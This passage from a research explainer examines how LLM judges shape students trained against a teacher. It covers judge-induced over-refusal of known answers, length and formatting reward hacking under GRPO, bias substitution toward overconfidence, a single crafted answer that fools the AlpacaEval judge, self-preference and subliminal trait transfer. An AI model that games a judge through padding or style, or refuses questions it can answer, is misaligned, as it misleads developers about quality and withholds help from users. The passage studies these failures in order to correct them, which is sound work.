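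These runs were short, and a penalty kept the students close to their starting point. Longer training or a weaker penalty might pass on more, so I trust the direction of this result more than the figure of one in a hundred.

#### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

The judge's verdicts on one kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. The training set contained 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge that accepted 35% of answers rejected 11 of the 12. It rejected even answers it considered likely to be correct. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but at that threshold it accepted only answers above 98%. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the 187 questions about former states' capitals whose answers it had known, but it still named nearly all the capitals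 of present-day countries.

To check the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and edited only those twelve verdicts. With a list that accepted about as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when none were. With a stricter list, it refused 31% when all twelve were favourable, 85% when four were changed to rejections, and 97% when none were favourable.

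The student still knew the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of those it had refused. It also refused most of the capitals that its judges would have accepted. The reward for "I don't know" probably contributes to this. A student that expects a kind of answer to fail more than half the time gets more reward for refusing than for answering, so moderate doubt can lead it to refuse every question of that kind.

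#### Why the jury and the averages missed it

A jury helps when its members make different mistakes, but these judges mostly made the same ones. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges was better overall than any single member at telling right answers from wrong. But when the jury was as strict as the single judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve capitals, and the students trained with it lost 85% and 95% of the category. A looser jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers didn't train with one.

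(Zhou's jury failed in the opposite direction. It accepted an answer only if models from three families all did, and it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the self-trained student produced.)

The usual measurements average over all questions, so they did not show the loss, and a developer would have seen an ordinary cautious model. Compared with students whose graders rejected right answers at random, the judges' students refused more questions of the kinds their judge doubted and fewer of the others. Overall, they withheld an answer they knew on 25.5 of every hundred questions, compared with 26.6 for the random graders' students.

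The problem also starts before the scores look bad. When two of the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored 81 to 82, about the same as at the usual threshold, and gave only a third as many wrong answers. But it was already refusing about 40% of the questions about capitals of former states, although this varied a lot from run to run. Someone would have to count refusals by type of question to see the loss.

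Yue and Vance suggest doing without a judge for this task. If at least 20 of the untrained student's 32 samples agreed on an answer, they used it as the key, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average this came within 0.2 points of using the real answer key, and the students kept about 90% of the capitals. It did worse in one of six settings, where the student was often confidently wrong, so the developer still needs some true answers to choose the cut-off.

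### What may carry over to comparisons with a teacher

The graders in that study scored one answer at a time on closed-book questions with short answers. Yue and Vance didn't test open-ended writing. I think the finding about knowledge should carry over fairly well, because its explanation doesn't depend on how the judge reaches its verdict. A student that loses to the teacher's library essay still receives only a score, not the savings figure in that essay.

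The lost category is harder to predict. Comparing two answers should cancel some of the judge's uncertainty about a kind of question, since it applies to both answers. If the student and the teacher both say "Rome", a judge that is unsure about ancient capitals can call it a tie, and if every comparison in a group is a tie, the student doesn't change. Answering "I don't know" also usually doesn't earn a guaranteed reward.

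The judge's doubt about a kind of content wouldn't cancel out if only some answers included that content. Suppose the judge distrusts cost estimates it can't verify, and some of the student's essays about a library include one while the rest stay vague. The vague essays would win more often, and the student might also stop giving estimates in essays about swimming pools and bus routes. Its win rate would rise, and nobody would notice the missing estimates unless they looked for them. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by recording what the winning and losing rollouts contain.

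### How many true labels a judge can replace

A developer who worries about all this can check the trained student against people's verdicts, and might hope that a judge would make this cheaper. The standard method has the judge score a large number of answers, then uses a small sample with true labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the method is worth at most

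1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many true labels as the developer actually has, however many verdicts the judge gives. They prove that when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then replace at most half of the labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

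The formula also applies to win rates, with people's preferences as the true labels. Suppose a student and its teacher are evenly matched, and the judge agrees with people 75% of the time whichever answer they prefer, which is about the rate Lei and colleagues measured for their judge. The correlation is then 0.5 and ρ² is 0.25, so a check that takes 1,000 human verdicts without the judge would take at least 750 with it.

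## Can the student win by writing longer answers or exploiting other surface features?

A student can raise its win rate by writing longer answers if the judge favours length for its own sake, even slightly. Developers can remove this incentive in several ways, but a correction can also remove useful content or push the student towards a different exploit.

### How a small bias grows

To follow the effect of length bias, add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

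P(rollout i beats the teacher) = sigmoid( s_i − s_T + γ(L_i − L_T) ),

where L is an answer's length in hundreds of words and γ is the strength of the bias. Let γ be 0.2. Of two equally good essays, the judge then prefers one that is 100 words longer 55% of the time, so the bias changes about five verdicts in a hundred.

Now suppose the teacher's library essay has 500 words, and the student writes four essays of exactly the same quality but different lengths.

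| Length of essay | Chance of winning | Advantage if the reward is that chance | Average advantage with one verdict each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 45.0% | −1.26 | −0.11 |
| 450 words | 47.5% | −0.63 | −0.05 |
| 550 words | 52.5% | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 600 words | 55.0% | 1.26 | 0.11 |

If the reward is the judge's win probability, GRPO gives the 600-word essay a large positive advantage and the 400-word essay a large negative one, because it magnifies small differences within a group. A bias a tenth as strong would produce almost the same advantages. If the reward is a single verdict, chance outweighs the bias in any one group, but the bias remains after chance averages out over thousands of groups. Real rollouts also differ in quality, so length supplies only part of the signal.

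Each update makes long essays a little more likely, so the essays in the next group are longer on average, and the longest again get the highest advantages. An essay no better than the teacher's would win 73% of the time at 1,000 words and 95% at 2,000, though a real judge's preference for length probably levels off sooner.

A penalty for straying from the starting model slows the drift. With β at 0.1, the ideal student's odds of writing the 600-word essay instead of the 400-word one rise only 2.7-fold. But neither *MiniMax-M1* nor SERL, the self-judging method of Ou and colleagues, uses this penalty.

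When the teacher's answer is longer, the student needs a longer answer to win. If the teacher's essay had 1,000 words, an equally good 500-word essay would win only 27% of the time, as if the teacher's essay were one point better. The student could make up the difference by writing a better essay or by adding 500 words, and adding words is probably easier to learn.

*Cliff* (2026) analyses how GRPO affects answer length when the reward is for correctness. GRPO pushes towards longer answers only when a group's correct rollouts are longer than its incorrect ones. Padding an answer doesn't make it correct, so it earns no extra reward in that setting, but it does make the answer more likely to win when the judge is biased towards length.

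Growth in length doesn't prove that the judge is biased, though. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token of a long answer gets a smaller update. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that this favours short answers among the winners and long ones among the losers. In an experiment in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under an alternative, GSPO, although only the loss function differed. A more direct check for bias is to pad some answers without adding content and see whether the judge's verdicts change.

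### Length in real training runs

MiniMax found that its judge favored long answers over concise ones that may have been better. Before reinforcement learning, it tried to correct this by varying the length and quality of the judge's training examples, adding adversarial examples and changing the judge's architecture. According to *MiniMax-M1*, such measures often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. This makes sense, because a judge that does well on a fixed set of answers hasn't been tested on the ones the student will learn to write.

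MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout training. When answers grew without a matching gain in task success or depth of reasoning, it recalibrated the judge immediately. It also used a length penalty, and clipped and normalised rewards to limit the effect of extreme values. Its report gives no length figures for the tasks this judge scored, so it's unclear how fast those answers grew or how often the judge needed recalibrating.

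*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that the average answer from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Arena-Hard doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under standard GRPO with a reward for chat quality.

Answers also grew in the re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization by Tsai and colleagues. These are the average lengths on AlpacaEval, in characters:

| | Llama | Mistral |
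|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,237 | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 3,281 | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 3,626 | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 3,786 | 7,506 |

The length of the teacher's own answers can't explain the growth, because GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the student's from the first round for Llama and from the second for Mistral. GPT-4o's rating instructions also listed concision as a criterion. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset left the average lengths almost unchanged, at 2,173 and 1,465 characters, so the growth seems to come from rating the student's own answers and training on the preferred ones. When open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as raters, the final averages were 3,185 and 7,699 characters, so GPT-4o isn't the only judge with this effect.

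The exact amount of growth is less informative, because a second Llama run with the full method reached 5,324 characters and a few very long answers pull the averages up. In the main Llama run, the median was 2,796 characters, and about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit.

Longer answers didn't always win more often. Between the second and third rounds, Mistral's answers grew by 40%, but its raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 fell from 40.2% to 37.9%. Tsai and colleagues point out that reward hacking would produce the same pattern, but they don't conclude that the growth was reward hacking, since longer answers can also be more informative.

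### Correcting for length

The best-known correction applies to evaluation. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval. They fit a regression to estimate how much the judge's preference depends on the difference in length, then predict the win rate with that difference set to zero. In the formula above, this means estimating γ and then dropping its term. With the benchmark's standard judge and opponent, the corrected win rates correlated at 0.98 with a ranking based on people's votes.

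The correction doesn't change the training reward, so the student still gains by writing longer answers. It is also less reliable when most of the student's answers are much longer than the opponent's, because the regression has few comparisons between answers of similar length. Tsai and colleagues didn't validate the correction on answers as long as the ones their students wrote.

In SERL, Ou and colleagues count a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and they multiply the reward for a win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. If a 550-word essay beats a 500-word one, its reward is multiplied by 0.91. If a 450-word essay beats the same 500-word one, its reward is multiplied by 1.11. When the student trained on summaries, the average length stayed near 600 tokens with this rule but passed 1,000 within a few iterations without it.

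The SERL student also improved on AlpacaEval without writing longer answers. Its raw win rate rose from 55.1% to 69.9%, while its average answer shrank slightly, from 3,100 to 3,017 characters. However, its stories grew by about a fifth.

A rule like this can overcorrect. With γ at 0.2, an essay that is as good as its 500-word opponent has an expected reward of 0.48 at 550 words and 0.53 at 450, so the student gains by writing less. The two rewards would be equal if the judge preferred an essay 100 words longer 60% of the time, but developers rarely know how large the bias is.

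The 20% limit also means that an essay much longer than the others has no valid comparisons, so it earns nothing even if it's the best. If a developer applied the rule to a single teacher's answer, a student writing 500 words against a 1,000-word reference would get no signal, so the teacher would have to match the student in length as well as strength.

Cao and colleagues give the shortest winner a reward of 1. Any other winner earns the shortest winner's length divided by its own, and every loser gets −1. If a 100-word essay and a 500-word essay both win and two others lose, the rewards are 1, 0.2, −1 and −1. Ignoring a separate reward for variety, these give advantages of 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The longer winner gets only a third as much reinforcement, even if the shorter one won because its randomly chosen opponent was terrible. The main ablations remove the comparisons or the reward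 for variety but not the length rule, so they don't show how well the length rule works.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports the most encouraging result, using a method that rescales the rewards in each group to discourage padding. The Qwen3 model's Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer length barely changed, from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Answers grew early in training and shrank again once performance stabilised, which suggests the student first learned what to include and then how to say it briefly. However, a judge also scores Arena-Hard, so the gain may partly reflect surface features that judges favour.

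### When the extra words are worth having

An essay that estimates the savings from closing the library and discusses who would lose by it needs more words than one that only praises reading. Suppose the savings estimate adds 150 words and makes the essay one point better. With γ at 0.2, the judge gives it a lead of 1.3 points, of which 0.3 is bias. A penalty of 0.2 points per 100 words would remove the bias and leave the one-point lead for quality.

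That number is hard to find. If the essays with costings in the developer's data are also the long ones, a regression will attribute the whole 1.3 points to length, or 0.87 per 100 words. After a penalty of that size, an essay with costings scores no better than one without, so training no longer encourages the student to include costings.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs that some newer reward models, trained to remove length bias, already overcorrect and are biased toward short answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in mathematics, models with such a bias are less likely to prefer a wordy correct solution to a concise wrong one.

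They suggest testing a length correction at several fractions of its full strength. If a weaker correction trains a better student than no correction does, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is removing something useful that goes along with length.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A length penalty can cause harm even when it shortens answers as intended. A judge may overrate several features at once, and when a developer penalises one of them, the student can still gain from the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Confidence is a likely substitute for length, because dropping expressions of doubt shortens an answer and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

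A simplified case from their proof shows when this happens. The reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations. Let ρ_c be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting student's answers, and ρ_q the correlation between length and quality. If the developer removes length from the reward, then after training with a penalty of strength β for straying from the starting model,

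average confidence changes by −ρ_c/β, and average quality changes by −ρ_q/β.

Confidence rises if confident answers tend to be short (ρ_c is negative), and quality falls if good answers tend to be long (ρ_q is positive).

Both correlations describe the starting student's own answers, but developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or lowers quality, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four starting students for which the same reward model and test set give identical scores, but the correction has a different outcome for each.

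One real experiment used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model that scores single answers. The experiment tested penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
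| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

It's less clear that overconfidence caused the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and a student trained to be brief may also do less working before it answers. The penalty was also harsh, at 8 points per 100 tokens. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same reward model on pairs of answers that people had ranked, and the better answer scored about 9 points higher on average. The penalty would nearly cancel that lead if the better answer were 100 tokens longer. A milder penalty might reduce accuracy much less.

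Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The correlation within a prompt is the one that matters in training, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

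None of the 30 published works surveyed on such corrections reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, though in two of those five it fell only in the new tests. Twelve showed that quality improved after training or selection but didn't track enough other features, and 13 didn't measure quality at that stage.

They advise using the corrected reward for a short training run, or to pick the best of several answers, with at least two different starting models. They then recommend measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sycophancy is on the list partly because it also correlates with length. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a personal conflict, those that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter. But in the training runs above, the length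 penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy. Such checks can rule out substitution only among the features a developer thinks to measure.

### Exploits that researchers planted

The growth in length and the overconfidence arose in ordinary training, but researchers found other weaknesses by deliberately trying to fool a judge. In 2025 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues wrote a single answer designed to exploit the AlpacaEval judge. A model that gave this answer to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The highest rate Tsai and colleagues report for any of their trained students is 70.2%, against a weaker opponent.

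A student is unlikely to find such a constant answer by chance in training. It can more easily learn to write longer answers, because rollouts vary in length from the start and each small increase can raise the reward. But the constant answer is still a strong reason not to treat a high win rate as proof of quality, even after a correction for length.

Zhou and colleagues tested judges with more ordinary features, such as a confident tone. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked, then had a model add a feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. A second model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

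| Judge | Length | Confident tone | Attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 41.2% | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| Prometheus, 7 billion, fine-tuned as a judge | 51.2% | 68.4% | 53.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion | 15.5% | 6.3% | 20.4% |

Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. Across the study's twelve biases, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, even though the rewriting favoured the worse answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias. These judges are fairly old, so the ranking of features is probably more useful than the percentages.

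A judge's accuracy on normal answers does not reliably predict how easily such features mislead it. Two reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama both judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but rewriting the answers reversed 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's. A developer choosing a judge for training should therefore test it on rewritten answers too.

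Zhou and colleagues reduced the biases by training judges on similar rewritten pairs, while largely preserving the judges' general accuracy. This method is close to the adversarial training MiniMax tried, so the improvement may not hold up once a student starts optimising against the judge. Zhou and colleagues tested only judges, so their results don't show which of these features a student would learn to exploit. A student trained by Geng and colleagues ended up with 81 bold headings per answer, but the researchers had deliberately built its training pairs to reward formatting.

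## What happens when the judge, the teacher and the student are related?

A judge may favour its own text or text that resembles it. When a student is trained against a teacher, this bias can change which rollouts earn the reward, and it can inflate the trained student's score on any benchmark with a related judge. The evidence supports choosing judges unrelated to both the teacher and the student, though shared components and training data can make such judges harder to find.

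### Bias or a correct verdict?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or people. This includes correct verdicts, as when a strong model writes the better essay and then prefers it. The bias is only the part of the preference that quality doesn't justify.

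"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by the other models and by people. For each pair of models, the two models' preferences for their own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%, so at least one was overrating itself. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90% for the other two models, and models that recognised their own text better preferred it more strongly. This suggests that recognition causes the preference but doesn't prove it.

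Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to separate bias from good judgement. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On a mathematics test, in cases where exactly one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen judge was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong.

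Even the 86% may not be self-preference, because a judge that got a question wrong may fail to recognise the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They reproduced four earlier studies with 16 models, and this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

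The average hides a pattern that matters for training. These are some of the results on AlpacaEval, where a majority vote of three other models decided which answer was worse:

| Judge | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over support for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
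| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen judge was close to guessing. The largest made fewer mistakes, but about half of its support for its own worse answers was real self-preference. Developers usually choose strong judges, so the 89.6% is probably too reassuring for them. The control may also remove too much, because if the substitute answer came from a model that writes like the judge, subtracting the judge's support for that answer also removes any preference for the style the two models share. That preference would still affect a training reward.

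### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Twenty other models then judged these pairs of equal answers in both orders. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias towards its own answers. It chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a given answer when it judged two other models, a difference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias against its own answers, −0.229.

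These figures depend on the pairs really being equal. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 limit, so many pairs probably weren't equal. On deliberately difficult cases, the equal and unequal labels matched three human experts' groupings 79.8% of the time.

The baseline also can't correct for the judge's ordinary taste in style. Either of the two outside answers can be the given one, so the baseline mostly measures how often the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes. A judge that likes bulleted lists and writes a lot of them would appear to favour itself. In training, it hardly matters whether the judge prefers its own answers or just their style, because bulleted lists are rewarded either way.

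Related models can share preferences. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. All 12 favoured their own, even after the researchers adjusted for how high each judge tended to score and how well each model wrote. Some also favoured captions from related models. For example, LLaVA-1.5 favoured those from other LLaVA models. The researchers suspect the cause is reused components and overlapping training data, which models with different names can also share.

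Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own answers when writing style is removed. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could identify which model made a selection half the time, against 10% by chance. But after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, self-preference was 0.003 points. It was 0.18 points before the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of two scores. This fits the idea that much of the bias comes from writing style.

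The bias returned when the prompt labeled the source of a selection. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it their own than when the prompt called it another language model's, whether or not the label was true. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

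### What the bias does to the reward

Let m measure how closely an answer resembles the judge's own writing, from 0 to 1, and let κ be the strength of the bias. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(rollout i beats the teacher) = sigmoid( s_i − s_T + κ(m_i − m_T) ).

Suppose the teacher's library essay scores 1 and the student writes two essays, one that scores 1 and one that scores 0.5. The table shows how often each beats the teacher's when the bias is worth one point.

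| What the judge favours | Better essay wins | Worse essay wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but quality | 50% | 38% |
| The teacher's essay | 27% | 18% |
| Both of the student's essays | 73% | 62% |
| A style shared by the teacher's essay and the worse essay | 27% | 38% |

A fixed bias towards the teacher's essay changes only how strong the teacher seems, as a fixed position bias does. The same is true of a label that doesn't change between rollouts, as in the judging prompt that presents the student's answer as one that may need improvement.

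A fixed bias towards the student makes the teacher seem weaker. In the earlier example with four essays, a bias of 2.5 points would have the same effect as lowering the teacher's score from 1 to −1.5, and would leave 63% of groups without a signal. Real biases may be more than half that large. If LongCat's verdicts are as consistent on its own answers as on others', it picks its own in about 81% of single comparisons between supposedly equal answers, which corresponds to a bias of roughly 1.4 points.

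The last row is the harmful case, because the worse essay now earns more. The student can earn more reward by copying the judge's phrasing and layout before it learns to write a better argument. In this formula the harm is limited, because once every rollout fully shares the style, they all get the same bonus and differences in reward depend on quality again. Real stylistic features may have no such limit, as the student with 81 bold headings per answer showed.

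If the judge comes from the student's family, the student's first rollouts already have the favoured style. Less typical rollouts lose part of that style's bonus, so the judge would discourage the student from moving away from its initial behaviour. The student can still learn, though. When Tsai and colleagues used raters from the students' own families, the Llama student kept 45% of its length-controlled gain against the older GPT-4 opponent, and the Mistral student matched the run with GPT-4o.

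### When a judge evaluates its own pupil

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that favour students trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, then had the three models judge the copies against one another.

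To measure leakage, take one copy and two judges. Let W_own be its win rate according to the judge that wrote its training data, and W_other its win rate according to the judge that wrote the opposing copy's data. The copy's score is

(W_own − W_other) / (W_own + W_other),

and the preference leakage score averages this over the two copies. If one judge gives a copy a win rate of 60% and the other gives it 40%, the score is 20%. It is a relative measure, and it equals the gap in percentage points only when the two win rates average 50%.

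| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral student, 7 billion | Qwen student, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Tsai and colleagues cite an average of about 24% when the same model both writes the data and judges. This is the 23.6% in the first row of the table, which averages two benchmarks for one student and one pair of judges. All six results in the table average about 15%.

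All the large scores involve Gemini, but the measure can't show which judge is responsible. The two copies are compared with each other, so a high score means only that each judge prefers its own copy more than the other judge does. One strongly biased judge could produce a high score alone. A score near zero is also ambiguous, since GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

Li and colleagues tested looser relationships between the models using only the Mistral student and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the model that wrote the data was replaced as judge by a close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o. With more distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 2.8%. The 3–9% that Tsai and colleagues cite for models of the same family comes from these figures.

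How the student learns matters as much. When GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between two answers to each prompt and the students trained on those choices with DPO, leakage was 5.2%. This setup is closer to training against a teacher, where the student receives verdicts rather than text. But it was a single stage of training on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers and reinforcing those the judge rewards. Many students are also first fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, so they pick up its style before the comparisons begin.

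Much of the leakage seems to come from style and format. The judges could hardly recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing, the kind of task for which developers use teacher comparisons.

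Sometimes one model writes the references, judges the rollouts and evaluates the result, as GPT-4o did for Tsai and colleagues. The student can then earn more reward in training by adopting that model's style, and the final test rewards the same style again. With leakage of 23.6%, a student whose win rate averages 50% across two judges would win 62% of comparisons according to the related judge and 38% according to the other. With leakage of 5.2%, it would win about 53% and 47%. A gain of 30 points would remain after correcting for either amount of leakage, but a narrow lead over the teacher might disappear.

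### Can an unrelated trait reach the student?

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of transfer called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer that animal, even after the researchers filtered the numbers, and the effect was stronger when teacher and student had the same architecture. In training against a teacher, a trait could pass this way whenever the student learns from the teacher's text, as in fine-tuning or training on preference pairs. If the teacher's answer is only a reference for the judge, a trait would have to pass through the judge's verdicts.

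Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preferences alone can pass on a trait. A neutral 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a second copy of the model served as judge. The researchers measured how much the probability the judge assigned to each sequence rose when the judge was told to love, for example, lions. The sequence with the largest increase became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. One student trained with DPO on these pairs, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

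The first student favoured the target animal more than the second on 96% of test questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, so labels alone can pass on a trait, though not reliably. However, this method subtracts the neutral judge's probabilities, so the labels reflect little except the animal prompt, while an ordinary judge's verdict also reflects all its other preferences.

When the judge instead read two sequences and named the one it preferred, the results were erratic. With a judge told to love the animal, the figures were 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, all below 50%, which means the students moved in the wrong direction. When the judge had also been trained to prefer the animal, the figures were 84%, 2% and 62%. This test is the closest to an ordinary comparison, and it doesn't show that such verdicts reliably transmit a trait.

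Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train students with 1 to 2 billion parameters on writing lists of numbers or invented words. The reward was the probability that a judge built from the same model as the student assigned to each list. They trained students in pairs, one with a judge that preferred one animal and the other with a judge that preferred another, and compared the two after 80 steps.

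Let B be the student's preference for the first animal over the second, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of their names. After one small update,

change in B ≈ η Σ A_i k_i,

where η is the learning rate, A_i is rollout i's advantage, and k_i measures how far making that rollout more likely also raises B. A judge that loves elephants can therefore pass this on only if it scores certain strings higher and those strings happen to push this particular student's weights towards elephants. With invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, the animal in the judge's prompt changed how large it liked the numbers to be.

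The trait passed to the student in 18 of 46 settings, despite a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The effects were small. In the median successful setting, the relative odds of the two names differed by about 6% between the paired students. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve settings, and the animals the students named changed in only two, which could easily be chance.

They also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student's description of its own manner had shifted reliably in six of twelve settings, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two. The largest shift in the answers implied by the students' probabilities was about one percentage point.

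The choice of judge mattered most. Transfer was not reliable in any of the 46 settings with a judge from another model family, or in any of the 16 with an 8-billion-parameter judge. These judges still scored strings differently depending on their animal, but the strings they favoured weren't the ones that affected the student. This is reassuring because a teacher or judge is usually larger than the student and often from another family, though an effect this small is easy to miss.

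None of these experiments compared rollouts with a stronger teacher's answer. One result suggests that coarse feedback could be enough for transfer. In two settings, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with their ranks, and the transfer did not detectably change. But those ranks came from probabilities, and a judge that reads two essays and picks the better one may rank them quite differently.

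### Choosing and checking the judge

The best-supported precaution is to use a judge from a third model family. Leakage falls as the judge becomes less related to the source of the training data, and the subliminal effects have so far depended on a close match between judge and student. The evaluator should also be unrelated to the training judge, or it may share the preferences that the student has learned to satisfy. Even an unrelated judge can be wrong, and judges from different laboratories often make the same errors.

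It is easy to remove authorship labels from the judging prompt, but harder to hide signs of authorship in the text itself. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in each answer, and judges became worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. But Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on answers from models trained on outputs from GPT-4's family, and found that paraphrasing the answers didn't help. The gap between GPT-4's errors in favour of those models and its errors against them rose from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Rewriting an essay before judging it also changes its style, which is part of what makes an essay good.

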